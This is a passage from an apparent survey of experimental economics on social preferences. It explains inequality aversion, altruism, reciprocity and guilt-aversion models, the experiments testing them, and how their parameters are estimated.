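When each point given up brought the recipient one point, students gave away 23 percent of the money, about as much as in ordinary dictator games. They gave more when the recipient gained more from each point. Out of 40 tokens, they passed on 12.8 on average when each point given up brought the recipient 3 points, and 8.0 when it brought only a third of a point.

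The GARP in the title is the generalized axiom of revealed preference, which tests whether a person's choices are consistent. Someone who picks A when they could have afforded B reveals that they consider A at least as good as B. If a person reveals this preference, either directly or through a chain of choices, they violate the axiom if they also pick B when they could have bought A and had money left over.

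For example, suppose a student has 40 tokens worth 3 points each to keep and 1 point each to pass on. The student keeps 5 and passes on 35, earning 15 points and giving the other person 35. When the values are reversed, the same student keeps 35 and passes on 5, earning 35 points and giving the other person 15. Each time, the student could have produced the other outcome with tokens left over, so the choices imply that the student preferred each outcome to the other. No utility function that rises with both payoffs can produce this pattern.

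Eighteen of the 176 students violated the axiom or one of its stricter versions, but a small adjustment would have removed the violations for all except three of them. Violations were far more common among simulated students who chose at random, at 78 percent with 8 choices and 95 percent with 11. However, anyone who always keeps everything passes the test automatically.

Andreoni and Miller then described the choices with a utility function that has a constant elasticity of substitution:

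U_i = [w × x_i^ρ + (1 − w) × x_j^ρ]^(1/ρ).

Here w is the weight on one's own payoff, and ρ, which is at most 1, determines how readily a person trades one payoff for the other. The elasticity, 1/(1 − ρ), is the percentage change in the ratio of the two payoffs when the price of giving changes by 1 percent. With ρ = 1, the function is a weighted sum, as in linear altruism. As ρ falls towards minus infinity, only the smaller payoff matters, and the person splits the money equally at any price. Values in between allow a dictator to give an intermediate amount.

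About 43 percent of the students fitted one of three types exactly. They either kept everything, always equalised the payoffs, or maximised the total by giving each token to whoever would get more points from it. Andreoni and Miller assigned the other students to the nearest type and fitted a separate function to each of these near-fit groups. The last three columns give the share of tokens that each near-fit group would pass on, according to its fitted function.

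| Type | Exact fit | Near fit | Together | Price ½ | Price 1 | Price 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Selfish** | 23% | 24% | 47% | 13% | 5% | 2% |
| **Equal-splitting** | 14% | 16% | 30% | 34% | 38% | 43% |
| **Total-maximising** | 6% | 16% | 22% | 62% | 28% | 9% |

Of the two generous groups, people who want to maximise the total payoff pass on fewer tokens as giving becomes more expensive, while people who want equal payoffs pass on more, because it then takes more tokens to equalise the payoffs. The often-quoted figure of 47 percent selfish includes many students who gave something. Fewer than a quarter of all the students never gave anything.

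People who split the money equally may want to make the lowest payoff as high as possible, rather than dislike inequality as such. In their survey *Preferences over Income Distributions*, Engelmann and Strobel (2007) note that equal splits fit both motives. When one person's gain is the other's loss, the two motives lead to the same division.

In a further task, 34 of the students each had a fixed number of points, for example 10 against another person's 130, and chose how much a point was worth to both of them, from 0 to 10 cents. At 10 cents, they would get $1 and $13. A Fehr-Schmidt player with an α above 0.083 would prefer that both get nothing. Only one student ever chose zero, but eight students, or 23 percent, chose less than 10 cents at least once, mostly when they were behind. The constant elasticity function cannot describe these eight, because it never gives the other person's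 money a negative value. Their choices between 0 and 10 cents also conflict with the linear version of inequality aversion, which predicts one extreme or the other unless the player is indifferent.

### Caring about the total and the lowest payoff

Charness and Rabin built their utility function from the two aims that the generous students seemed to have:

U_i = (1 − λ) × x_i + λ × [δ × lowest payoff + (1 − δ) × total payoff].

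The player's own payoff also counts in the total and may be the lowest. The parameter λ runs from 0 for a selfish player to 1 for one who cares only about the group, and δ is the part of this concern that goes to whoever has least. With two players, the formula becomes

- (1 − λδ) × x_i + λ × x_j for a player who is ahead, and
- x_i + λ(1 − δ) × x_j for a player who is behind.

So the other person's money matters less when that person is richer, but a gain for them never lowers the player's utility. For example, a player with λ = 0.8 and δ = 0.5 values payoffs at 0.6x_i + 0.8x_j when ahead and x_i + 0.4x_j when behind. As a dictator, this player gives exactly half, because each unit given raises utility by 0.2 (0.8 − 0.6) until the split is equal and lowers it by 0.6 (1 − 0.4) after that.

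In the running example, the same player values mutual cooperation at 4.2, exploiting a cooperator at 3, cooperating with a defector at 2 and mutual defection at 1.4. Cooperation is therefore dominant, and mutual cooperation is the only equilibrium between two such players. An inequality-averse player cooperates only when fairly sure that the partner will too. Concern for the total could therefore explain why people cooperate without much confidence in others. The concern has to be fairly strong, though, because cooperating with a defector requires λ(1 − δ), the weight on a richer person's money, to be at least 0.25, and Charness and Rabin estimate that this weight is near zero on average.

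The formula also implies that responders accept every offer in the ultimatum game. Charness and Rabin acknowledge this. They attribute rejections to anger at unfair treatment and include that anger in a fuller version of the model.

### What simple choices can show

Charness and Rabin tested these ideas with choices between two pairs of payoffs. In the pairs below, the chooser's own payoff comes first.

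When 26 students chose between (400, 750) and (400, 400), 69 percent chose (400, 750). Anyone with a positive α should choose (400, 400), since equality costs them nothing here, so most of these students were unwilling to hold another person back to avoid being behind. But their choice doesn't show that they wanted a larger total, because, as Fehr and Charness observe, a selfish person gets 400 either way and could also choose (400, 750). In an experiment by Fisman, Kariv and Markovits, 60 percent of the participants whose preferences could be identified maximised their own money and considered the other person's only to break ties. The 31 percent of students who chose (400, 400) weren't necessarily averse to inequality either, because a competitive person who wants to do as well as possible relative to others would make the same choice.

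Part of this ambiguity disappears when the chooser must give up a little money to get the larger total. When the options were (375, 750) and (400, 400), about half of the students in both cities chose (375, 750). They gave up 25 so that someone else could gain 350 and end up ahead of them, which neither selfishness nor inequality aversion can explain. However, the sacrifice is so small that a linear altruist would make it with an a of only 0.07. The choice therefore shows that many people care about a richer person's gain, but not that they care much.

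The choice of (400, 400) is harder to interpret. Students who made it may have wanted the extra 25, equal payoffs or a higher lowest payoff. To reduce the role of self-interest, Charness and Rabin asked people to choose for two others while their own payoff stayed the same. When the options were 400 each or 750 for one person and 375 for the other, 46 percent chose 400 each. That rose to 82 percent when the alternative was 1,200 for one and nothing for the other, so people who want a larger total also care about who gets it.

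A related experiment by Charness and Grosskopf compared willingness to help with willingness to hurt. Of 108 participants, 67 percent took 600 instead of 625 when this raised the other person's payoff from 625 to 1,200. Only 12 percent did so when it lowered the other person's payoff from 1,200 to 600.

Charness and Rabin gave 36 students a choice between (200, 800), with the 200 for themselves, and (0, 0). A responder offered 20 percent in the ultimatum game faces the same choice, but here nobody had made an offer. All 36 took the 200, although a Fehr-Schmidt player with an α above one-third would have chosen (0, 0). This suggests that ultimatum responders object to the proposer's conduct and not only to the unequal payoffs. The evidence is limited, however, because even after another player had turned down an equal split, only 6 of 58 students chose (0, 0).

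Charness and Rabin qualify these results because they chose the games themselves and because Fehr and Schmidt's explanations need only a minority of people to be inequality-averse.

### Economics students and other people

In *Inequality Aversion, Efficiency, and Maximin Preferences in Simple Distribution Experiments*, Engelmann and Strobel (2004) used groups of three to separate the motives further. Economics students in Berlin chose one of three divisions of money, and in most treatments their own payoff was the same whichever they chose.

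In one treatment of Engelmann and Strobel's experiment, the chooser got 8 and decided whether the other two got 16 and 5, 13 and 3, or 10 and 1. A Fehr-Schmidt player prefers 10 and 1 because, compared with 16 and 5, it narrows the gap to the richer person by 6 and widens the gap to the poorer one by only 4. One student out of 30 chose it, while 70 percent chose 16 and 5. In another treatment, where the chooser got 12, 53 percent gave the others 5 and 4 rather than 11 and 2 or 8 and 3. This option had the smallest total but gave the poorest person the most. Engelmann and Strobel concluded that concern for the total and the lowest payoff, together with selfishness, explained most of the choices, and that inequality aversion added little.

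Fehr, Naef and Schmidt (2005) objected in *The Role of Equality and Efficiency in Social Preferences* that economics students are unusual because they chose to study economics and learned in their first semester that a larger total is desirable. Fehr and colleagues repeated a treatment in which the chooser gets 4 and is always the poorest, so concern for the lowest payoff cannot affect the decision. The headings show what the other two people receive.

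| Group | Number | 14 and 5 | 11 and 6 | 8 and 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Berlin, economics (original)** | 30 | 60% | 7% | 33% |
| **Munich, economics** | 109 | 58% | 15% | 28% |
| **Munich, other subjects** | 83 | 25% | 20% | 54% |
| **Zurich, economics** | 58 | 53% | 16% | 31% |
| **Zurich, college students** | 36 | 22% | 22% | 56% |
| **Zurich, law and medical students and bank employees** | 162 | 33% | 15% | 52% |

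Economics students were about 25 percentage points less likely than the others to choose the most equal division. Political views made practically no difference. The experiment does not show whether studying economics changes people or attracts people who already care about the total payoff. In either case, results from economics students are a poor guide to how much weight other people give to equality.

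The reply is less conclusive about the motive. A competitive person would also choose 8 and 7, because this leaves the two richer people with the least money between them. And a quarter to a third of the non-economists in the larger samples still chose the largest total. Fehr and colleagues also criticise the statistical analysis behind the original conclusion, because its measures of the total, the chooser's own payoff and the two kinds of inequality are linearly dependent. At least one has to be left out, and the motives that appear to matter depend on which is omitted.

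The setting also affects the balance. Economics students who had just played an ultimatum game chose the largest total less often, by 15 percentage points in this treatment and 25 in a similar one. Fehr and colleagues suspect that bargaining had led the students to see the others as opponents.

### When people have earned the money

In all these experiments the money is a gift from the experimenter, so an equal split is the obvious standard of fairness. Dictators give much less when they have worked for the money. In their survey, Engelmann and Strobel describe an experiment by Cherry, Frykblom and Shogren in which dictators earned $10 or $40 in a quiz and not even the experimenter could see who gave what. Between 92 and 97 percent gave nothing. Such secrecy alone roughly halves gifts, so only part of the effect comes from earning the money.

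Cappelen, Hole and colleagues (2007), in *The Pluralism of Fairness Ideals*, asked what people consider fair when both players helped to produce the money. They gave 96 students at a Norwegian business school 300 kroner each (about 50 US dollars at the time). A random draw determined whether a student's investments would double or quadruple. Each student could invest 0, 100 or 200 kroner in each of two games with different partners. In each game, both partners then proposed how to divide their combined income, and chance determined which proposal counted.

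Suppose the first player invests 200 and quadruples it to 800, while the second invests 100 and doubles it to 200. Three fairness ideals divide the total of 1,000 differently:

| Ideal | Principle | First player | Second player |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Strict egalitarian** | Everyone gets the same | 500 | 500 |
| **Liberal egalitarian** | Shares follow investments | 667 | 333 |
| **Libertarian** | Everyone keeps what they produced | 800 | 200 |

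A liberal egalitarian holds people responsible for their choices, here the investment, but not for luck, here the rate of return. If the first player had invested only 100 at the high rate and the second 200 at the low rate, each would have produced 400. Strict egalitarians and libertarians would then both give each player 400, but a liberal egalitarian would give the second player 533.

Offers do not reveal these ideals directly, because most people also want money for themselves. In the original division, a first player who offers 200 may be a libertarian acting on principle or a strict egalitarian taking 300 more than seems fair. A model that assumes equality is fair would treat both as people with little concern for fairness. Cappelen and colleagues therefore gave each player a personal fair share m and a utility that, apart from its scale, is

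V = y − k × (y − m)²/(2X),

where y is what the player takes, X is the total and k is the strength of the concern for fairness. Unless this exceeds the total, the player takes m + X/k. The median player in their estimates, dividing 1,000 and believing that half is fair, offers about 350 and so takes 150 too much by their own standard. With the same k, this player would offer about 183 as a liberal egalitarian and 50 as a libertarian.

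Fair offers average half of the total under all three ideals, because whatever one player should get, the partner should get the rest. The average offer therefore cannot show which ideals the students held, so Cappelen and colleagues looked at how offers changed with investments and rates of return. They estimated that 43.5 percent of the students were strict egalitarians, 38.1 percent liberal egalitarians and 18.4 percent libertarians. These percentages are population shares rather than counts of students identified by ideal, because 75 of the 96 students offered less than any of the three ideals required.

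Inequality aversion alone therefore fails to describe more than half of these students, whose idea of fairness depended on how much each player had invested. But the investments were a weak sign of merit, because 85 students invested all 300 kroner. When one player had put 200 kroner into a game and their partner 100, the partner had usually put their other 200 into a different game. People might reward investment more if it reflected greater effort or sacrifice.

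## Reciprocity and beliefs about intentions

Reciprocity means rewarding people who seem kind and harming people who seem unkind, even at a cost to oneself. The utility functions described so far leave it out, because they depend only on the money each player gets, or on what each player contributed if the players produced the money. A reciprocal player also cares about the other player's reasons for acting. This could explain why people often reject a low offer in the ultimatum game but, as Charness and Rabin found, accept the same division when nobody has proposed it.

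### The same offer with different alternatives

Experimenters cannot observe a proposer's intentions directly, but they can change what else the proposer could have offered. In *On the Nature of Fair Behavior*, Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2003) used mini-ultimatum games in which the proposer chose between two offers. One offer always gave the proposer 8 and the responder 2, while the other varied from game to game.

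| Alternative to 8/2 | Responders who rejected 8/2 |
|---|---|
| **5/5** | 44% |
| **2/8** | 27% |
| **8/2 (no real choice)** | 18% |
| **10/0** | 9% |

Responders were about five times as likely to reject 8/2 when the proposer had passed over an equal split as when the proposer had passed over 10/0. If responders cared only about payoffs, the alternative would make no difference, because accepting always leads to 8 and 2 and rejecting always leaves both players with nothing. A Fehr-Schmidt responder with an α above one-third, for example, would reject 8/2 in all four games.

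A proposer who chooses 8/2 (8 for themselves, 2 for the responder) looks greedy if the alternative was 5/5, more excusable if it was 2/8, and generous if it was 10/0. But 18 percent of responders rejected 8/2 even when the proposer had no choice. Bad intentions cannot explain those rejections, but inequity aversion can, so responders probably react to both the proposer's intentions and the unequal split.

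A later online experiment at the University of Hamburg found a similar pattern among 427 responders. When the alternative was 5/5, 57 percent rejected an 8/2 offer, compared with 36 percent when the proposer had no real choice and 32 percent when the alternative was worse for the responder. Rejecting cost responders little on average because the experimenters paid only about one in ten of them.

### How Rabin measures kindness

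Rabin (1993) proposed the first general model of reciprocity in *Incorporating Fairness into Game Theory and Economics*. The model covers two-player normal-form games and measures a player's kindness by comparing what they give the other player with what they could have given.

Suppose Row expects Column to play a particular strategy. Each of Row's own strategies then gives Column a certain payoff. Let h be the highest of these payoffs and min the lowest. Some of Row's strategies may be wasteful, meaning that another strategy would make one player better off and neither worse off. Let l be the lowest payoff Column can get if Row avoids wasteful strategies. The equitable payoff, e, is halfway between the two limits:

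e = (h + l)/2.

Row's kindness to Column is the difference between what Column gets and this equitable payoff, as a share of the whole range:

f_Row = (Column's payoff − e)/(h − min).

Kindness is zero if Row gives Column the equitable payoff or cannot affect Column's payoff. It ranges from −1 to 0.5, and falls below −0.5 only if Row hurts Column wastefully.

Row also forms a belief about Column's kindness, written f̃_Column. The calculation is the same, but it uses what Row expects Column to do and what Row thinks Column expects Row to do. Row's utility is then

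U_Row = x_Row + f̃_Column × (1 + f_Row).

Row gains utility by being kind if Row thinks Column is being kind (f̃_Column is positive), and by being unkind if Row thinks Column is being unkind (f̃_Column is negative). The product of the two kindnesses alone would lead to the same choices. Rabin also adds f̃_Column as a separate term so that unkind treatment leaves a person worse off than the money alone would, even if they can take revenge.

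A fairness equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which each player maximises this utility and correctly predicts both what the other will do and what the other expects.

### The running example with different stakes

Baumann and Baumann (2025), in *Some Thoughts on Rabin Fairness*, work through the running example with every payoff multiplied by a positive number X. If Column cooperates, Row can give Column 3X by cooperating or nothing by defecting. Neither choice is wasteful, so the equitable payoff is 1.5X. Cooperating has a kindness of (3X − 1.5X)/3X = 0.5, and defecting has a kindness of −0.5. If Column defects, Row can give Column 5X by cooperating or X by defecting. The equitable payoff is 3X, and the kindnesses are again 0.5 and −0.5.

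Row's utility depends on which outcome both players expect:

| Expected outcome | Row cooperates | Row defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Both cooperate** | 3X + 0.75 | 5X + 0.25 |
| **Both defect** | −0.75 | X − 0.25 |

When both players expect cooperation, defecting earns a player an extra 2X in money but lowers their fairness payoff by 0.5. Mutual cooperation is therefore a fairness equilibrium only if X is at most 0.25. Mutual defection is an equilibrium for every X, because defecting against a defector earns more money and also repays unkindness. There is no equilibrium in which one player cooperates and the other defects, because the cooperator would want to retaliate.

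At the original payoffs, where X = 1, the model therefore predicts defection. Rabin leaves the units of the payoffs open, so the threshold of 0.25 doesn't correspond to a particular amount of money. If we multiply the fairness term by a reciprocity weight θ, the condition becomes X ≤ θ/4, so two people with a θ of at least 4 could cooperate at the original payoffs.

In every prisoner's dilemma, cooperating has a kindness of 0.5 and defecting has a kindness of −0.5. Mutual cooperation is an equilibrium whenever the temptation to defect, T − R, is at most θ/2, and the other payoffs don't matter. This agrees with the finding that cooperation falls as temptation rises. But the fixed kindness values also imply, implausibly, that giving up 2 to give a partner 3 is as kind as giving up 2 to give them 300.

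Reciprocity has the same difficulty as inequity aversion in explaining a 40 percent cooperation rate. If Row thinks Column will cooperate with probability p, Column's expected kindness is 0.5p − 0.5(1 − p) = p − 0.5. When p is below one-half, this is negative and Row has no reason to cooperate, however large θ is, so a group of reciprocal players with correct beliefs could not sustain a 40 percent cooperation rate.

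### Do people become less fair when more money is at stake?

In the Fehr-Schmidt model, multiplying every payoff by X doesn't change how players behave. Rabin deliberately made fairness matter less as X rises, by putting fixed limits on kindness but not on money. The fairness equilibria are roughly the outcomes where both players maximize each other's payoffs or both minimize them when stakes are very small, and roughly the ordinary Nash equilibria when stakes are very large. Rabin expected most people to reject 10 cents out of a dollar but the vast majority to accept $1 million out of $10 million.

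A pricing example in the same article can be used to calculate the size of this effect. A seller names a price while a buyer names the most they will pay, which is the simultaneous ultimatum game with different labels. If the sum to be divided is S, the largest share the proposer can take in a fairness equilibrium is 2S/(1 + 2S). With a reciprocity weight of θ, the responder's minimum share is θ/(θ + 2S). If θ is 5, this minimum is a plausible 20 percent when S is 10, but only 2.4 percent when S is 100.

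In the data of Oosterbeek and colleagues, offers fall only slightly when the sums are much larger. The model correctly predicts that offers fall, but with a fixed θ it predicts far too large a drop.

### Why beliefs have to be part of the utility function

Some of these preferences cannot be turned into a new table of payoffs. Rabin illustrates this with two people, Row and Column, who each choose between opera and boxing. They get nothing if they go to different events. If they meet at the opera, Row gets 2X and Column gets X. If they meet at the boxing, Row gets X and Column gets 2X.

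Suppose Row is sure that Column will go to the boxing. If Row thinks Column expects to meet there, Row sees Column as coordinating and prefers to go too. If Row thinks Column expects Row to be at the opera, Row sees Column as giving up money to lower Row's payoff. For X below 1, Row then prefers to go to the opera and lower Column's payoff in return. Column's action and all the payoffs are the same in both cases, so Row's strict preference changes only because Row's belief about Column's expectations changes.

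In psychological games, a player's utility depends on beliefs as well as actions. Geanakoplos, Pearce and Stacchetti introduced these games in 1989, and Rabin showed how to derive them from ordinary monetary payoffs. Reciprocity requires both first-order beliefs, about what the other player will do, and second-order beliefs, about what the other player believes.

Intentions also depend on having a choice. If the rules of the running example force Column to cooperate, Column's kindness is zero, and a reciprocal Row defects for any X. A Fehr-Schmidt player with a β above 0.4 would still cooperate, since the payoffs are unchanged. Rabin concedes that people probably don't ignore a forced cooperator completely, and says the result is extreme because his model leaves out altruism.

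In Rabin's model, maximising one's own money is never kind, because kindness requires a sacrifice. Rabin proves that, if the kindness measure has no sudden jumps, every game has an equilibrium in which neither player is kind, although the players may have to randomise. Baumann and Baumann observe that the theory does not explain why two strangers who meet once should reach a friendly equilibrium instead.

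Which equilibrium players reach can matter even when the money is the same. In one example, two shoppers find the last two cans of soup. If both grab or both hold back, each gets one can, worth X. Each shopper's utility is X + 0.75 when both hold back and X − 0.25 when both grab, so a quarrel leaves each worse off by 1 even if the soup is worth almost nothing.

### Judging the person instead of the action

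In 1998, David Levine proposed a simpler explanation. Players have fixed degrees of altruism or spite, and they care more about people they believe to be altruists. Player i's utility is

U_i = x_i + [(a_i + λa_j)/(1 + λ)] × x_j,

where a_i and a_j are the two players' own altruism, between −1 and 1, and λ, from 0 to 1, is how strongly i responds to the altruism of j. If λ is 0, this is ordinary linear altruism. With λ = 0.5, a player whose own altruism is 0.4 puts a weight of 0.4 on the money of someone equally altruistic and a weight of 0.07 on the money of someone whose altruism is −0.6.

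In Levine's model, players don't know each other's altruism but can infer it from each other's choices. Suppose 60 percent of responders would accept 8/2 and everyone would accept 5/5. A proposer then prefers 8/2 to 5/5 only if their weight on the responder's money is below about −0.05. Offering 8/2 therefore signals spite, which makes the responder more willing to reject it. If the alternative is 10/0, which responders are more likely to reject, almost any proposer has reason to choose 8/2, so the offer reveals little. The model can reproduce the main pattern in the mini-ultimatum games without a psychological game, because the beliefs are about what kind of person the proposer is.

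The model does poorly in the dictator game. The weight on the recipient's money is always below 1, so the model predicts that no dictator would give up 1 to bring the recipient 1. A selfish responder with λ = 0.5 would also reject 2 out of 10 only if they believed the proposer's altruism was below −0.75, which is a harsh judgement to base on one stingy offer.

### When one player moves first

Rabin's model doesn't explain why someone would reward trust that also benefits the person who trusts. In one example, a partner can split the profits now, for 5X each, or leave the money in the project and rely on the other partner to share 12X equally later. If the first partner expects an equal split, trusting also brings them more money, so it doesn't count as kind in the model and the second partner has no reason to share. Rabin thought people might well reward such trust and left this for future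 work.

Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger adapted the theory to sequential games in 2004. Their players revise their beliefs as they see what others do, and they measure kindness in money instead of as a share of the range. Suppose the first player in the running example has cooperated, and the second player thinks the first expected them to cooperate in return with probability q. The first player then expected to give the second 5 − 2q, compared with 1 from defecting, which would have led to mutual defection. This is 2 − q more than the equitable payoff. The second player can give the first 3 or nothing, so cooperating has a kindness of 1.5 and defecting one of −1.5. With a reciprocity weight of Y, the second player cooperates if

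3 + 1.5Y(2 − q) ≥ 5 − 1.5Y(2 − q), or Y ≥ 2/[3(2 − q)].

A second player with a Y above two-thirds always cooperates, and one with a Y below one-third never does. Between these values, the second player cooperates with some probability in equilibrium, which is two-thirds when Y = 0.5. Expecting cooperation weakens the second player's reason to cooperate, because the more confidently the first player expected a reward, the less generous the first player's cooperation was.

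The two theories predict opposite effects of raising the stakes, mainly because they scale kindness differently. When kindness is measured in money, doubling all payoffs quadruples the product of the two kindnesses, so reciprocity matters more relative to money and the threshold for Y falls by half.

Falk and Fischbacher (2006) combined reciprocity with inequality. In their model, the unkindness of an offer is the gap between the two players' payoffs multiplied by an intention factor. For an 8/2 offer, the gap is 6. The factor is 1 if the proposer could have offered 5/5, and it falls to a lower value, which varies from person to person, if the only alternative was 2/8, 8/2 again or 10/0. The model explains why responders reject 8/2 most often when 5/5 was possible, and why some reject it even when the proposer had no choice. But it predicts the same rejection rate in the other three games,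 where the actual rates were 27, 18 and 9 percent.

Under Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's measure, the equitable payoff is 5 when the alternative is 2/8 and 3.5 when it is 5/5. An offer of 2 should therefore seem less kind when the alternative is 2/8, but responders rejected it less often in that case. In the Hamburg experiment, raising the equitable payoff didn't consistently raise rejections either. The experiment's four-option games also count against Falk and Fischbacher's measure, because options that should be irrelevant under it changed the rejection rate. People seem to judge an offer by its alternatives, but neither measure correctly describes how they do so.

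### Guilt about disappointing someone

Guilt aversion is another preference that depends on beliefs. Here, guilt doesn't mean discomfort at being ahead, as it does in the Fehr-Schmidt model, but discomfort at giving someone less than they expected. Battigalli and Dufwenberg developed the theory, and a simple version for two players is

U_i = x_i − g × max(what j expected to get − what j gets, 0),

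where g is the strength of the guilt. Suppose Column cooperates in the running example and expects Row to do so with probability p. Column then expects to get 3p, and Row disappoints them by that amount by defecting. Row cooperates if 3 ≥ 5 − 3pg, which means that pg must be at least two-thirds.

Two players with a g above two-thirds can therefore sustain mutual cooperation. They can also sustain mutual defection, since nobody who expects defection is disappointed by it. Guilt can also leave one player exploiting the other, which is impossible in Rabin's model of reciprocity. If Column defects and confidently expects 5, Row's defection would leave Column 4 short, so Row cooperates for any g of at least 0.25 and gets nothing. Column feels no guilt, because Row expected nothing.

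### How equilibria shift with the reciprocity weight

Finding all equilibria of a psychological game by hand is laborious, because every change of strategy also changes the beliefs that determine utility. In *Expectation vs. Reality*, Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues (2024) extended PRISM-games, a program for checking formal models of interacting agents, to search for these equilibria automatically. For each combination of actions that the players might use, the program solves an optimisation problem and keeps the equilibrium with the highest total utility. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of actions, so the method works only for small games.

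One test case is an ultimatum game in which the proposer offers either a fair split of 5 each or a greedy split of 9 for the proposer and 1 for the responder. If the responder rejects the greedy offer, both get nothing. The players move simultaneously. Each player's utility is their money plus their reciprocity weight (θ₁ for the proposer, θ₂ for the responder) times the product of the two players' kindnesses, which are measured in money.

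When the weights θ₁ and θ₂ are both zero, the program finds an equilibrium in which the proposer is greedy and the responder accepts. When both are 1, the proposer is fair and the responder accepts. The thresholds between these outcomes can be calculated from the utilities in Kwiatkowska and colleagues. If the responder is certain to accept, the proposer's utility is 9 − 9θ₁ from the greedy offer and 5 + 9θ₁ from the fair one, so the greedy offer is at least as good only if θ₁ is at most 2/9. Once the proposer has made the greedy offer, the responder's utility is 1 − 9θ₂ from accepting and 9θ₂ from rejecting, so the responder accepts only if θ₂ is at most 1/18. A very small desire for revenge is enough to make the responder reject the greedy offer, because the responder gives up only 1 by rejecting it.

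If only the responder is reciprocal, the outcome can be uncertain. With θ₁ = 0 and θ₂ = 0.1, the proposer is greedy two-thirds of the time and the responder chooses to reject four-ninths of the time. As θ₂ rises, greedy offers become less common because the proposer has to take more care to avoid rejection.

But a higher weight doesn't guarantee a friendlier outcome. With both weights at 1, the greedy offer followed by rejection is also an equilibrium. The program doesn't report it because the total utility is lower, at 11.25 each instead of 14. Neither player gets any money here, and their utility comes entirely from hurting someone who is hurting them. Rabin's extra term prevents this odd result by making mutual hostility unpleasant for both.

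### The difficulty of observing beliefs

The mini-ultimatum experiments are good evidence that responders' decisions depend on what else the proposer could have offered, but they don't measure beliefs. Responders might be reacting to the proposer's intentions, as Rabin assumes, or to the proposer's character, as Levine assumes. They might also be punishing the proposer for violating a norm that requires an equal split when one is available.

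Dhaene and Bouckaert tested Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's theory of reciprocity by asking players in a sequential prisoner's dilemma and a mini-ultimatum game what they believed. The behaviour of second movers in particular fitted the theory well. Pelligra tested the theory by changing what the first player in a trust game would have got by not trusting. This changed how kind it was to trust, but not how much the second players gave back.

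Telling people what their partner has done gives mixed results. Second movers in some sequential prisoner's dilemmas reward cooperation often enough to make it worthwhile for the first mover. But in an experiment by Shafir and Tversky, only 16 percent of participants cooperated after learning that their partner had cooperated, 3 percent after learning that the partner had defected, and 37 percent when they didn't know what the partner had done. The difference between 16 and 3 percent fits reciprocity, but the 37 percent does not, since a reciprocal player should be most willing to cooperate when sure that the partner has cooperated. Some people may cooperate under uncertainty because they reason as if their own choice affected their partner's.

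Stated beliefs are also hard to interpret. Fehr and Charness point out that belief-dependent preferences are difficult to identify because the beliefs are endogenous: they arise within the situation the researcher is trying to explain. People who have decided to defect may tell themselves that their partner would have defected too. Generous people may assume that others are like them and so expect generosity. In both cases, beliefs and choices are correlated even if the beliefs didn't cause the choices.

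Ellingsen and colleagues (2010) tested guilt aversion by asking recipients how much they expected to get and passing the answers on to the people deciding how much to give. Givers could then base their second-order beliefs on these answers instead of guessing. If guilt aversion were strong, givers who learned of higher expectations should have given more, but the correlation between expectations and giving was close to zero. The positive correlations in earlier experiments, where people had to guess what others expected of them, may therefore have come largely from generous people expecting others to think as they do.

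## Estimating the parameters and the mix of types

A utility function predicts what someone will do only once its parameters have values. In the running example, a Fehr-Schmidt player who expects the partner to cooperate will also cooperate if β, the dislike of being ahead, is 0.5, but will defect if it is 0.3. Researchers estimate β and α (the dislike of being behind) by offering people choices between amounts of money and finding the point at which they switch from one option to the other.

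### Turning choices into numbers

Blanco, Engelmann and Normann (2011), in *A within-subject analysis of other-regarding preferences*, measured both parameters in 72 students, none of whom studied economics. To find α, they had each student play the responder in an ultimatum game over £20 and accept or reject every possible whole-pound offer. A responder who finds accepting and rejecting an offer of s equally good has

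α = s/(20 − 2s).

Because offers were in whole pounds, this point lies somewhere between the highest offer a student rejected and the lowest one they accepted. The student's answers therefore give a range for α:

| Lowest acceptable offer | Range of α |
|---|---|
| **£2** | 0.06 to 0.13 |
| **£5** | 0.33 to 0.50 |
| **£8** | 1.17 to 2.00 |
| **£9** | 2.00 to 4.50 |
| **£10** | 4.50 or more |

The ranges widen as the lowest acceptable offer approaches half, and someone who insists on half could have any α from 4.5 upwards. Blanco, Engelmann and Normann (2006), in an earlier version with the same title, report that eight of the 61 students they analysed insisted on half. They assigned these students an α of 4.5, which accounts for about half of the study's average α of 1.18. Another nine students had an α recorded as zero. A student who accepts even an offer of nothing could have a negative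 α, meaning that they like a richer person to have more, but the ultimatum game cannot reveal this.

An ordinary dictator game shows only whether β is above or below 0.5, so Blanco and colleagues used a list of 21 choices to measure it. One option was always £20 for the student and nothing for the other person. The alternative was an equal split that rose from £0 each to £20 each. Taking the £20 is worth 20 − 20β, so a student who is indifferent between this and x each has

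β = 1 − x/20.

Someone who prefers £20 for themselves to £10 each, but prefers £11 each to the £20, has a β between 0.45 and 0.5. About one in ten students left the other person with nothing even when both could have had £20. Sharing would have cost them nothing, so their β may be negative, but Blanco and colleagues recorded it as zero.

The main analysis excludes 11 of the 72 students because they switched back and forth in one of the lists or had no single lowest acceptable offer.

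### Reciprocity and beliefs get into the estimates

The formula for α assumes that responders reject offers only because they dislike being behind. But in the mini-ultimatum games of Falk and colleagues, responders also reacted to what else the proposer could have offered. A researcher who used rejections of 8/2 to measure envy would conclude that 44 percent of people have an α above one-third if the alternative was 5/5, but only 9 percent if it was 10/0. An α estimated from an ultimatum game therefore probably reflects some anger at the proposer as well as envy.

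Proposers' offers are an even less reliable guide to β, because they depend on what the proposer expects the responder to accept. Fehr and Schmidt assumed in 1999 that proposers were risk-neutral and knew how often responders would reject each offer. Blanco and colleagues point out that a selfish but cautious proposer might offer half. In their data, half was also the most profitable offer, earning a proposer £10, compared with an average of about £9.60 for offers of £8 or £9 and £9 for offers of £6 or £7. Selfish and inequality-averse proposers who knew the rejection rates would all have offered half, so a researcher could not have told them apart by their offers. The differences in earnings were also so small that a slight dislike of risk, or a slightly wrong guess about the responders, could change the best offer.

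The list of choices used to measure β avoids both problems, since the other person does nothing and there is nothing to predict.

### The distribution Fehr and Schmidt chose

In 1999, Fehr and Schmidt wanted to check whether a single population could account for behaviour in several different games. They assumed that it contained four types of people:

| α | β | Share |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0 | 30% |
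| **0.5** | 0.25 | 30% |
| **1** | 0.6 | 30% |
| **4** | 0.6 | 10% |

Fehr and Schmidt based the values of α on ultimatum experiments in which some responders rejected almost anything short of half, others insisted on at least a third and others on at least a quarter. They based β on proposers' offers. About 40 percent of proposers offered half, which in the model implies a β of at least 0.5, and Fehr and Schmidt gave them a β of 0.6.

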